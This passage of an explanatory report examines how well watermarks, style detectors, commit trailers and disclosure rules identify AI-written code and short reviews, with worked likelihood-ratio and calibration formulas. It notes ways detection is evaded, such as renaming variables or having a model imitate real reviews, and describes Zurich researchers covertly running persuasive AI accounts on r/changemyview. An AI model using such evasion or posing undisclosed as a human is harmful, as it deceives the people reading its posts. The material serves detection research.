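| Plain green count | 10.9 | 29.4 | 8.0 | 24.3 |
| EWD | 44.5 | 60.5 | 35.1 | 66.4 |
| Bayes rule | 63.9 | 83.2 | 43.6 | 91.3 |
| Bayes rule, prompt unknown | 29.8 | 44.7 | 28.9 | 66.8 |

The last row is closest to the maintainer's position, since a contributor rarely includes the prompt. A flag at the 1% setting would still be useful evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 30, but the detector would miss seven marked snippets in ten. Editing the code lowers the detection rate further. When Huang, Su and colleagues replaced half of the variable names in the MBPP solutions with random strings, the Bayes-rule detector's detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 43.6% to 14.8%. It fell to 6.7% when they replaced all the names.

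A stronger watermark is easier to detect but more likely to break the program. Gu and colleagues measured both effects on StarCoder. In their table, "working" is the percentage of problems the model solved on the first attempt, and "caught" is the percentage of marked solutions detected with fewer than 5% false positives. Their models and settings differ from those in the first table, so rows can be compared only within each table.

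| Watermark | HumanEval, working | HumanEval, caught | MBPP, working | MBPP, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | – | 37.8 | – |
| Green list | 25.3 | 65.2 | 24.2 | 71.8 |
| SWEET | 30.1 | 78.9 | 32.2 | 53.6 |
| Invisible Entropy | 29.4 | 78.7 | 30.1 | 53.4 |
| EXP-Edit | 33.6 | 8.5 | 37.5 | 4.4 |

EXP-Edit preserves the model's probabilities. It did almost no damage to the code, and its detector did little better than chance. SWEET and Invisible Entropy lost fewer working programs than the plain green list because they left the forced tokens alone. (Gu and colleagues trained Invisible Entropy's small network on MBPP, so HumanEval is the more independent test of it.)

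Newer work has not removed the trade-off. *RMCW* (2026) tested several watermarks on MBPP with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and all of them reduced the share of working programs, to between 13.3% and 36.6%. *TIDEmark* (2026) used LLaDA 2.1, a diffusion model, which fills in tokens out of order. With two watermarks designed to preserve the model's probabilities, LLaDA 2.1 solved 77% and 79% of HumanEval, but the detector caught only 14.6% of the solutions at a 5% false-positive rate, a likelihood ratio of 2.9.

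Better programming models may make detection harder in general, because they concentrate probability on fewer next tokens. In experiments by Huang, Su and colleagues, at a 1% false-positive rate, the Bayes-rule detector caught 98% of HumanEval solutions by Llama-2-7B, a general-purpose model, and 64% of those by StarCoder2, which specialises in code. Both models are old and weak by current standards.

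A model can use the available choice more fully by writing several versions of the whole snippet and keeping one that suits the key. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) describes a watermark called SeqMark that does this. It converts each version into a vector that represents its meaning, divides the space of vectors into accepted and rejected regions, and keeps a version from an accepted region. On MBPP, CodeLlama-7B solved 33.6% of problems with SeqMark and 33.8% with no watermark. The detector caught 86% of the marked snippets, compared with 62% for SWEET.

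False positives weaken what otherwise looks like the best result on short code. SeqMark's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 76%. If the test set had equal numbers of marked and human snippets, the detector also flagged about 27% of the human ones, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of only about 3. The design makes false positives hard to avoid because a short function gives the detector only one piece of evidence, whether the function's vector is in an accepted region, and some human code will land there by chance.

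*WaterSearch* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) also selects among candidates, but it works chunk by chunk and scores each candidate on its green tokens and its similarity to unmarked output. With detection rates held at about 95% or higher, this improved the quality of code completions in 21 of 24 comparisons, but generating five candidates at every step takes extra computation.

Names and comments are the easiest parts of code to watermark, and also the easiest to remove a watermark from. *PromptMark* (2026) instructs the model to use green words there and sends the code back for revision when too few appear. Strict rules about green words often led to names that looked forced. An adaptive version separated marked from unmarked MBPP solutions almost perfectly with Google's Gemini. HumanEval solutions had fewer names and comments of their own, which left less room for the mark.

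Watermarks are easier to detect in longer code, as they are in longer prose. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) compared solutions to 250 programming problems by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. GPT-4.1's code was longer, with room for 92 watermark bits on average compared with 52 for Llama-4-Maverick's, and its watermark survived alterations better. Studies of code watermarks often test passages longer than the prime-number function. *Signature filtering* (2026) describes a standard setup in which the model writes 200 tokens even when the material comes from HumanEval or MBPP. Detection rates from that setup will tend to be too high for ten lines of code.

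### Judging code by its style

If the contributor's model had no watermark, or the maintainer has no key, a detector can use only the wording. Gu and colleagues tried six detectors that don't need a watermark, including GPTZero and DetectGPT, on the StarCoder solutions. The chance that a detector scored a random AI snippet higher than a random human one ranged from 45% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. With false positives kept below 5%, the detectors caught between 3% and 17% of the AI snippets.

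Those detectors were designed for prose, and *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that seven text detectors also had serious difficulty with code, because its grammar and the way it expresses meaning are so different. Training on code helps, as long as the new code resembles the training examples. *AICD Bench* (2026) tested detectors on code that doesn't, using two million samples from 77 AI models in nine programming languages. The best detector at telling human from AI code under these conditions was a simple statistical classifier, and even that did worse than random guessing. This suggests that the clues it had learned pointed the wrong way on the new code. Detectors also did particularly badly on code that people and AI had written together.

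Programming habits help explain why the clues are so weak. Many projects run a formatter, such as Black for Python or gofmt for Go, which rewrites code to a standard layout. This removes differences in spacing and line breaks that might have distinguished a tidy model from an untidy person. Black also changes most single quotation marks to double ones, so even watermarked code may lose some of the tokens that carry the watermark. Linters, which check code against a project's rules, push names and structure towards the same conventions.

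Shared idioms remove much of what is left. Programmers learn `for i in range` and `import numpy as np` from the same tutorials and public code that models learn from. The prime-number function is a textbook exercise, and thousands of people have probably written something close to it. In the terms used earlier, the distance between human and AI versions of such a function is small, and a formatter cannot increase it because it processes both in the same way.

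### What a commit records

A maintainer can also check the code's commit message in Git, the system that most software projects use to track changes. Git stores each change as a commit, with an author, a date and a message. The message can end with lines called trailers. If a programmer worked with Anthropic's coding agent, one trailer might begin `Co-authored-by: Claude`, and the website GitHub will then show Claude as a co-author.

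Many coding agents add this line themselves. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found that agents usually name the user as the main author and themselves as co-author. Less often, an agent appears as the sole author or adds a trailer such as `Generated by: Claude`. A simple text search can find these commits. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author and co-author fields for "claude", "cursor" and "copilot", ignoring case because agents don't always follow GitHub's spelling.

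A trailer is good evidence that an agent took part in a commit, mainly because few people have a reason to credit an AI they didn't use. It works as well for one line as for a thousand, since it doesn't depend on the wording of the code. But anyone can type a trailer, and it applies to the commit as a whole. *Agentic Much?* (2026) gives the example of a commit that names Claude Code as co-author and adds 75 lines across two files. If `is_prime` were among those lines, the trailer would not show whether Claude wrote the function or only added tests for the programmer's code. Some repositories also contain an AGENTS.md file with instructions for coding agents, which shows that somebody prepared the project for agents but is even weaker evidence of who wrote a particular function.

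A missing trailer is weak evidence against AI authorship. Some agents don't add one, a user can delete the line before publishing the commit, and code pasted from a chatbot never had one. Suppose 40% of commits with AI-written code carry a trailer and no other commits do. A missing trailer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, which lowers a 50% probability of AI authorship only to 37.5%.

Some projects therefore ask contributors to declare their use of AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) examined such rules and found that their main purpose is to help maintainers review the code. Projects commonly recommend naming the tool, describing how much it did and adding a trailer. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing computing infrastructure, asks LLM agents and people who submit work through them to disclose this in the title of a pull request, the proposal to add a change.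 It offers "expedited processing" in return.

The open-source AI assistant picoclaw goes further and requires contributors to declare every pull request "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" or "mostly human-written". These categories capture mixed authorship better than a detector's yes or no, but the last one covers both code with AI suggestions and code with no AI at all, so a truthful contributor who chose it would leave the maintainer unsure whether a model had suggested the ten lines. It is also unclear how often contributors to any of these projects follow the rules.

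### Estimating AI use across GitHub

Nobody can reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote one short function, but researchers have estimated the share of functions that AI writes. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) applied a detector to more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The share was 5% in 2022, according to *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, a summary from Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where several of the researchers work. The data end in early 2025, so the current share may be much higher.

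For a 2025 preprint, Daniotti and colleagues collected human-written functions, most of them from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. They then trained a detector based on GraphCodeBERT, a model that represents a function by its tokens, comments and the flow of data between its variables. When given an AI function and a human one, both left out of its training data, the detector rated the AI function as more likely to be AI-written 96.4% of the time.

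The researchers didn't simply count flags. If the detector flags a share d of all functions, some of those flags are false and some AI functions have escaped. The corrected estimate of the AI share is

(d − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

As an illustration, suppose the detector catches 90% of AI functions and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If it flags 33.2% of all functions, the formula gives an AI share of (33.2 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 29%. At that base rate, 21% of the flagged functions would be human work, so a flag on a single function would still be weak grounds for an accusation. The formula can subtract those false positives from the total, but it can't show which functions they are.

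Averaging also reduces random error. With the same assumed rates, an estimate from eight functions has a standard error of about 21 percentage points. With 400 functions, a fair-sized repository, it is about 3 points, and with 10,000 it is 0.6. Random error hardly matters in an estimate for a whole country. According to the preprint, noise in the eight-function windows used to follow individual developers over time probably made the measured effects of AI on productivity look smaller than they were.

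Averaging can't correct an error that runs in the same direction everywhere. If human programmers had come to write more like AI by 2024, and the real false-positive rate was 15% instead of 10%, the same 33.2% flag rate would mean an AI share of 24%. The researchers tried to guard against this by including some newer human functions in the training data. Estimated AI use also started near zero in 2020 and jumped after the releases of GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, which is somewhat reassuring but mainly supports the false-positive rate on older code. The AI examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and the failures in AICD Bench show how badly a code detector can do on models and projects unlike those in its training data.

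This risk is greater for a single repository than for a country. Differences in style partly cancel out across 160,000 developers, but one project's house style may trigger false positives in every file. A maintainer could measure the project's false-positive rate by running the detector on its code from before 2020, when humans wrote almost all of it, and then use that rate in the formula. The result might be a fair estimate of how much of the project's code AI has written since then, but it would not show whether a person or an AI wrote `is_prime`.

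## A fifty-word review or comment

A moderator at an online shop wants to know whether an AI wrote this review of a kettle:

> I bought this kettle three months ago and use it every day. It boils quickly, pours well and looks good on the counter. The lid is a little stiff, and the cord could be longer. For the price, though, I'm very happy with it and would gladly buy it again.

The fifty-word review is roughly 60 tokens long. Its writer had far more freedom than the writer of the prime-number function, but the shop has no watermark key, and the review may not carry a watermark. The moderator therefore needs a detector that doesn't rely on one. In tests on texts of about this length, detection rates have ranged from about 9% to over 99%, so the result depends heavily on the detector and on how closely the texts in the published tests resemble the shop's reviews.

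### How a detector scores the wording

The simplest detectors use an ordinary language model to measure how predictable a text is. The model gives each token in the review a probability based on the tokens before it, and the detector averages the logarithms of those probabilities to get the text's log-likelihood. Models mostly write tokens to which other models also assign high probability, so machine text tends to score higher than human text. A related score, log-rank, uses each token's rank among the model's candidates instead of its probability.

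Both scores also depend on the subject. A review of a rare musical instrument contains improbable words whoever wrote it. Binoculars tries to correct for this with two related models. It divides the text's average surprise under one model (the log-likelihood with the sign reversed, or the logarithm of perplexity) by the average surprise expected at the same positions from the two models' predictions. If the expected surprise is 3.0, an actual surprise of 2.7 gives a score of 0.90, and 2.4 gives 0.80. Low scores suggest a machine, and *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gives 0.85 as the usual threshold.

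Researchers call these detectors zero-shot because they need no labelled examples. Trained classifiers learn from collections of human and AI texts. Some use measurements such as how much sentence length varies. Others start with a language model such as RoBERTa and train it further to tell the two collections apart. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, the commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and "burstiness", the variation in surprise across a text. The kettle review has only four sentences over which to measure any variation.

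### Three detectors from 10 to 200 tokens

Janga and Zhan tested log-likelihood, log-rank and Binoculars on much shorter passages than most studies use, and finished collecting their data in November 2026. Their human texts came from Wikipedia, the AG News collection and Amazon product reviews, all from before chatbots were publicly available. Two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, wrote the machine texts. Each prompt gave the first sentence of a human passage as the topic and set a maximum length. The models generated half of the passages by random sampling and the other half by always choosing the most probable token.

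Janga and Zhan then cut every passage to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens. They had 2,000 human passages for each corpus and length, except that only 102 news articles reached 200 tokens. The log-likelihood and log-rank scores came from GPT-2, and the Binoculars scores came from two versions of Falcon-7B. The table gives the percentage of machine passages that each detector caught. Thresholds were set separately for each length, with a target of flagging 5% of human passages.

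| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 13.0 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 21.6 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 21.1 | 29.3 |
| 200 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 59.1 |

At 50 tokens, Binoculars is about 4.3 times as likely to flag an AI-written passage as a human one. If AI wrote one in ten of a shop's reviews, a flag would raise the probability that AI wrote a given review from 10% to 32%. At 10 tokens, the log-likelihood detector flagged a larger share of the human passages (4.8%) than of the machine ones, so a flag was very slight evidence that a person had written the passage.

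Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of text and the model that wrote it. At 50 tokens, Binoculars caught 41% of the Amazon reviews, but only 14% of the news passages and 11% of the Wikipedia ones. The result for reviews is encouraging for the kettle case, but Janga and Zhan set the threshold on all three corpora together, so the false-positive rate on reviews alone may not be 5%. At 200 tokens, log-likelihood caught 61% of Llama's passages but only 12% of Mistral's, while Binoculars caught nearly 60% of both.

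### Why a threshold drifts with length

A detector usually has one threshold, which its makers set using passages of several hundred tokens. Janga and Zhan worked out what happens when someone applies that threshold to shorter text.

Suppose the score is an average over the tokens, and that higher scores point to a machine. (For Binoculars, this means reversing the sign.) On human text, each token's contribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the tokens were independent, the average over n tokens would have a standard deviation of σ/√n, so an average over 50 tokens would vary twice as much from text to text as an average over 200. Neighbouring tokens depend on one another, but this multiplies the spread by about the same factor at every length, so the ratio stays at about two.

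A threshold set on texts of n₀ tokens is at μ + zσ/√n₀, where z is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1%. On texts of n tokens, the threshold is still at the same score, but the standard deviation is now σ/√n. The threshold is then only z√(n/n₀) standard deviations above the human average, which gives

false-positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that falls below x. If the threshold comes from 200-token texts and the comment has 50 tokens, √(50/200) is one half. The threshold is 1.16 standard deviations above the average instead of 2.33, and 12.2% of human comments exceed it. At 10 tokens, the rate is 30%.

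The formula assumes that the average score of human texts is the same at every length, which is true for Binoculars, at 0.899. With a threshold set to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, the formula predicts that Binoculars will flag 36% at 10 tokens and 21% at 50. Janga and Zhan measured 29% and 17%. With the actual spread of scores at 10 tokens, the formula also gives 29% for that length. A shop that used the 200-token threshold could expect to flag about one in six human-written 50-token comments.

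Log-likelihood errs in the opposite direction. GPT-2 has almost no context for the opening words of a passage, so it gives them low probabilities, and in a very short passage those words dominate the average. The average log-likelihood of human text fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, so the typical probability of a token dropped from about 3% to 0.4%. Binoculars largely avoids this problem because the opening words are hard for both of its models to predict, so the expected surprise rises along with the actual surprise.

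When the human average changes with length, the full formula adds the difference between the two human averages, measured in standard deviations at the new length, to z√(n/n₀). For log-likelihood, the threshold that gives a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens is −2.77. Human passages of 10 tokens average −5.48 with a standard deviation of 1.37, so the threshold is about two standard deviations above their average, and the predicted false-positive rate is about 2.5%. The measured rate was 1.0%. The rate is low because the long-text threshold flags almost no short comments, including those written by machines. Machine passages of 10 tokens average only −5.35, so by the same calculation the detector would catch about 1% of them.

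### A threshold for each length

The remedy is to compare a short text with human texts of the same length. If k out of m human reference texts score at least as high as the new one, the detector calculates

p = (1 + k) / (m + 1)

and flags the text when p is at or below the chosen false-positive rate. With 999 old reviews of about 50 words and a rate of 5%, it flags the kettle review if no more than 49 of them score as high. An honest new review from the same population is equally likely to land at any place in the ranking, so its chance of a flag is at most 5%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Zhu and colleagues had already proposed separate thresholds by length in 2025, as Janga and Zhan acknowledge.

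Janga and Zhan repeated the random division of their texts 300 times, and the average false-positive rate stayed between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector and length. Wider length groups worked less well. With one threshold for all passages from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars wrongly flagged 10.6% of the shortest and 1.4% of the longest.

The number of reference texts matters too. With 100 human passages of 50 tokens, the true false-positive rate for Binoculars could easily be anywhere from 1.9% to 10.2%, depending on which passages were in the sample. With 1,000, the range narrowed to between 3.7% and 5.9%. The reference texts also have to resemble the suspected text. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold that flagged 5% of all human passages flagged 13.2% of those from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from AG News. The kettle review needs a threshold based on product reviews, preferably old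 ones from the same shop.

### How much text is enough

Length-specific thresholds control false accusations but can't add evidence that the text lacks. To catch 80% of machine texts, a detector needs their average score to be 0.84 of a machine standard deviation above the threshold. The threshold itself is 1.645 human standard deviations above the human average if the false-positive rate is 5%. The difference between the two averages has to cover both distances, and both shrink as the text gets longer. Solving for the number of tokens gives

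n = (1/ρ) × ((1.645 σ_human + 0.84 σ_machine) / (μ_machine − μ_human))²

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, allows for the dependence between neighbouring tokens. This is the formula behind the 298 tokens in the earlier simulated example, which used a stricter false-positive rate of 1%.

On real 200-token passages, the average log-likelihoods were −3.46 for people and −3.00 for machines, with standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.46. Because these figures describe whole passages, the formula gives the required length as a multiple of the current one. That multiple is 5.5, so log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens. The same calculation from the 10-token scores gives a multiple of about 600, or 6,000 tokens. The two answers differ because the formula wrongly assumes that the averages and the spread per token don't change with length, so its results are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

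Binoculars needs less text. Working backwards from its detection rates at 50 and 200 tokens, and assuming equal spreads for human and machine scores, the formula gives between 350 and 420 tokens, or about 300 words. (Binoculars scores aren't normally distributed, so this too is rough.)

Janga and Zhan also propose a rule for when the detector should abstain. The operator chooses a minimum true-positive rate and estimates, for each length, what fraction of machine text the detector catches at the calibrated threshold. If even the upper end of the confidence interval is below the minimum, the detector returns "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text of that length. The rule doesn't use the text's own score, so the false-positive guarantee still holds.

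With a minimum of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length. With 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. With 30%, all three gave verdicts at 200 tokens but not at 100. The kettle review would get no verdict under any of these settings.

For a moderator deciding whether to accuse someone, though, a minimum likelihood ratio would be a better rule than a minimum true-positive rate. A detector that caught 20% of AI comments and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human ones would have to abstain if the minimum true-positive rate were 50%, even though it would be 200 times as likely to flag an AI comment as a human one, a likelihood ratio of 200.

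### Trained classifiers on short posts

Janga and Zhan did not test trained classifiers, which do much better on short text when it resembles their training data. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of detector on the same posts. These include real messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages, and replies that two open-weight models wrote to the same threads in the style of the same users. The models received a profile of each user and, in half of the cases, examples of the user's earlier replies. The AI posts averaged 136 characters, about half the length of the kettle review.

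Binoculars scored a random AI post as more machine-like than a random human one 66.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, did so 96.9% of the time. On posts of more than 150 characters, the figures were 78% and 99%. Both were tested on the same posts, so the difference came from the detectors and from the classifier's training on similar posts.

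Trained classifiers can also do worse on short texts. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) studied detectors for Kazakh, using human texts from before ChatGPT and AI texts from several current models. At its default threshold, a classifier based on mDeBERTa, another multilingual model, wrongly flagged 7.6% of full human passages of 120 to 320 words. When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, it flagged 24.4% of them.

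The drift formula doesn't explain this increase, because the classifier doesn't simply average a score over the tokens. Ozaman traces part of the increase to the training data, where 18.5% of the machine texts had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. The classifier had learned to associate short texts with AI. When Ozaman added training texts from two Kazakh-built models, one of which wrote especially short answers, the share of 50-word human excerpts flagged at the default threshold rose to 82.2%.

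Ozaman fixed most of this by setting the threshold to flag 1% of full-length human passages on topics that the classifier had not trained on. The original classifier then flagged 1.0% of the 50-word human excerpts and 67.5% of the machine ones. That gives a flag a likelihood ratio of about 67, compared with 4.3 for Binoculars in Janga and Zhan's test. The ratio is uncertain because 1.0% of the 394 human excerpts is only four texts.

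The human and machine texts in Kazakh may also have been unusually easy to tell apart. The human texts were extracts from published pages, while the machine texts were complete compositions. Digits appeared in 86% of the human passages but only 28% of the machine passages. On full-length passages, a simple statistical model using only 23 surface measurements ranked the two kinds of text almost as well as mDeBERTa did. Ozaman therefore treats these results as an upper limit for real submissions.

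Other studies also found that detectors do worse on shorter texts. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, shortened student essays of about 300 words to at most 250, 200, 150, 100 and 50 words. All four detectors became weaker. RoBERTa declined least and did best on the shortest texts, but its performance there was still very limited. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), classifiers trained separately for each length ranked scientific texts of 250 characters correctly over 99% of the time, and texts of 50 characters 82% to 88% of the time. In *EnsemJudge* (2026), classifiers for very short Chinese texts improved considerably when they were trained on short examples.

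### Pangram and GPTZero below fifty words

The best published results on very short text come from commercial detectors. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and on texts about the same topics by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. About 160 of the human texts, and a similar number from each model, had fewer than 50 words. The table shows the error rates on the short reviews, with a range across the four models for missed AI texts.

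| Short texts | Pangram, human flagged | Pangram, AI missed | GPTZero, human flagged | GPTZero, AI missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 1.9 | 0–1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5–13.4 |
| Restaurant reviews | 2.5 | 0–6.7 | 3.3 | 6.7–20.0 |

On Amazon reviews, these rates imply a likelihood ratio of about 53 for a Pangram flag and 31 for a GPTZero flag. An older open-source RoBERTa detector, trained on GPT-2 output, wrongly flagged 29% to 49% of the short human texts, so a trained classifier isn't necessarily a good one. Jabarian and Imas left Originality.ai out of this comparison because it returned an error about length instead of a score for some of the texts.

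There are several reasons to expect worse results on the kettle review. One is that the samples are small. The error rates imply about 67 human Amazon reviews, and one false positive among 67 would be compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 8%. At that rate, Pangram's likelihood ratio would be about 12.

The thresholds also favoured the detectors. For the main results, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each detector and genre that best separated human from AI writing in the same texts they were testing, and they appear to have done the same for the short texts. For Pangram on Amazon reviews of all lengths, the best threshold was a score of 0.0077 out of 1. A moderator would naturally take a score of 0.01 to mean that a human wrote the review, but this threshold would label it AI.

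Many of the AI texts were also easy to recognise. The prompt gave each model a topic and a target length but did not ask it to sound like an ordinary customer. The human Amazon reviews averaged a seventh-grade reading level, while three of the four models wrote theirs at grade 12 to 14. In one published example, the human text is a flippant blog entry about people with dwarfism. Given the matching prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write hurtful jokes and offered other wordplay. The study counts this refusal, which any moderator could recognise without software, as an AI-written short text.

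Pangram itself is more cautious about short text and sets a minimum of 50 words. Its website explains that a few words around a typical AI word such as "delve" don't provide enough context. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the minimum was 75 words in January. The kettle review is exactly 50 words long, so it meets the current minimum.

The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reported the company's best-known accuracy claim, one mistake per 24,000 documents for Pangram 4, which came out in July. Kharisma (2026) points out in *Pangram 4 review* that this is a false-positive rate for long English texts in complete sentences, and that the detector isn't intended for texts under 50 words.

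Detectors have done well in independent tests on longer text. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram and GPTZero on passages of about 500 words. Neither flagged any of 495 human passages, and together they missed only two of the 297 that AI models had written from a simple prompt. When the models imitated an author's style from five sample passages, Pangram missed 10% and GPTZero 11%. None of these studies repeated the imitation test with commercial detectors on 50-word texts, but someone who wants a fake review to pass could easily give a chatbot a few real ones to imitate.

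The amount of surrounding text can change a detector's verdict on a passage even when the words stay the same. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram classified a section of about 300 words from one of his essays as entirely AI-written and the full essay of about 5,000 words as entirely human, both with high confidence. When he cut the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram again classified it as human. This is one writer's experience and doesn't establish an error rate, but a moderator who pastes in only the suspicious part of a longer comment should expect some instability in the verdict.

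A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for both on essays from before ChatGPT when only "AI" verdicts counted. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted too. GPTZero's rose tenfold when both "mixed" and less confident verdicts counted.

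### Why the results differ so much

The choice of detector explains part of the gap between 9% and 99%. Trokhymovych and colleagues' classifier beat Binoculars by a wide margin on the same posts. Log-likelihood and Binoculars reduce a text to one average, while a trained classifier can use particular phrases, punctuation and the order of ideas.

Much of that advantage disappears on unfamiliar texts. Trokhymovych and colleagues tried their detectors on Fox8-23, a collection of posts by real AI-powered accounts on Twitter. The classifier that did best on the original posts ranked 96.9% of pairs correctly there but only 71.4% on Fox8-23, and Binoculars fell to 55%. A classifier from another research group ranked 99.9% of pairs correctly on its own kind of data and 62% on Fox8-23. The Fox8-23 accounts had posted messages that revealed an AI was writing them, so Trokhymovych and colleagues warn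 that more advanced bots may be harder to detect.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in classifiers that use measurable features of style. One trained on the PAN collection missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 and 0.4% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. Another, trained on the COLING collection, missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini ones. The two had learned to use different features. The COLING classifier relied heavily on the number of paragraphs, which is no help in judging a comment that has only one.

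Test design can change the result just as much. On full-length essays, Gehring and Paaßen's RoBERTa classifier caught 99.8% of AI essays at a 5% false-positive rate when the test included only purely human essays and essays that a model wrote from the assignment. In a second test, they counted human essays that an AI had corrected or rewritten as acceptable and added other kinds of AI essays for the classifier to catch, and its detection rate fell to 39%. A shop that lets customers fix their English with a chatbot faces a task like the second test.

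Janga and Zhan made detection harder by using old scoring models and cutting passages off at an exact token, often in mid-sentence, which removed any clues in the ending of a complete review. They also made it easier by using AI texts from two small models with a plain prompt and no attempt at disguise. Their figures cover three detectors and shouldn't be taken as a limit on what any detector can do with 50 tokens.

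If AI wrote one in ten reviews, a Binoculars flag would raise the probability that a review was AI-written to about 32%. A Pangram flag would raise it to about 85% at the rates Jabarian and Imas measured, or to 58% if the true false-positive rate were 8%. Any of these probabilities could justify a moderator looking more closely at the account and its other posts, but even at 85%, about one in seven flagged reviewers would be innocent.

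### Reviewers who write in a second language

A false-positive rate for reviewers in general may not hold for people who write in a second language. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues described earlier, seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of the essays by non-native writers. The usual explanation is that these writers use common words and simple constructions, which are easy for a language model to predict. If so, any detector that treats predictable wording as a sign of AI will penalise them.

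Later results are mixed. Ozaman cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues that also found a penalty for non-native writers of English, and a Czech replication by Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický that found no systematic bias. Janga and Zhan cite a study by Park, Jeong and Kim of 13 detectors and 135,389 pairs of documents, in which false-positive rates on human text ranged from 0% to 100%. That study identified editing style as a confounding factor, so some apparent bias against non-native writers may reflect how someone edited the text. Because the rates vary so widely, bias is better assessed for each detector separately.

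For Pangram, the recent evidence is more favourable, though limited. Pangram (2026) reports that the version it released in May wrongly flags non-native writers of English less often than the previous one. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a test by the blogger Cremieux on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2%. But many African authors have used English since childhood, so the result doesn't settle the question for second-language writers. The articles were also much longer than a product comment.

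None of these studies measured false positives on 50-word comments by second-language writers. Janga and Zhan say they did not test such writers, and recommend separate calibration for them. If Binoculars wrongly flagged 10% of second-language reviewers instead of 5%, and caught the same share of AI texts, the likelihood ratio of a flag at 50 tokens would fall from 4.3 to 2.2. A shop could measure the rate by running its detector on short reviews that second-language customers wrote before 2020, but it would need several hundred such reviews, and it seldom knows which customers write in a second language.

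## An account that posts many short messages

A moderator can learn little from a fifty-word comment about who wrote it, but the account that posted it may have posted a hundred more. Weak evidence from each comment can add up to strong evidence about the account. Knowing whether an account is a bot is often more useful than knowing whether AI wrote a single comment, both for a moderator enforcing a forum's ban on bots and for a regulator enforcing a law that requires bots to identify themselves. In one well-documented case, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit for four months.

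### The experiment on r/changemyview

The forum r/changemyview has nearly 4 million members. They post opinions and invite others to argue against them, and a poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, but the Zurich team posted them from November 2024 to March 2025 through accounts that posed as ordinary users.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own draft, describes how software picked new posts and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. In the first, the language models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a version of GPT-4o trained on earlier delta-winning comments wrote the reply. The software generated 16 candidate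 replies for each post, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. The AI comments won deltas 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the condition, compared with 3% for human replies.

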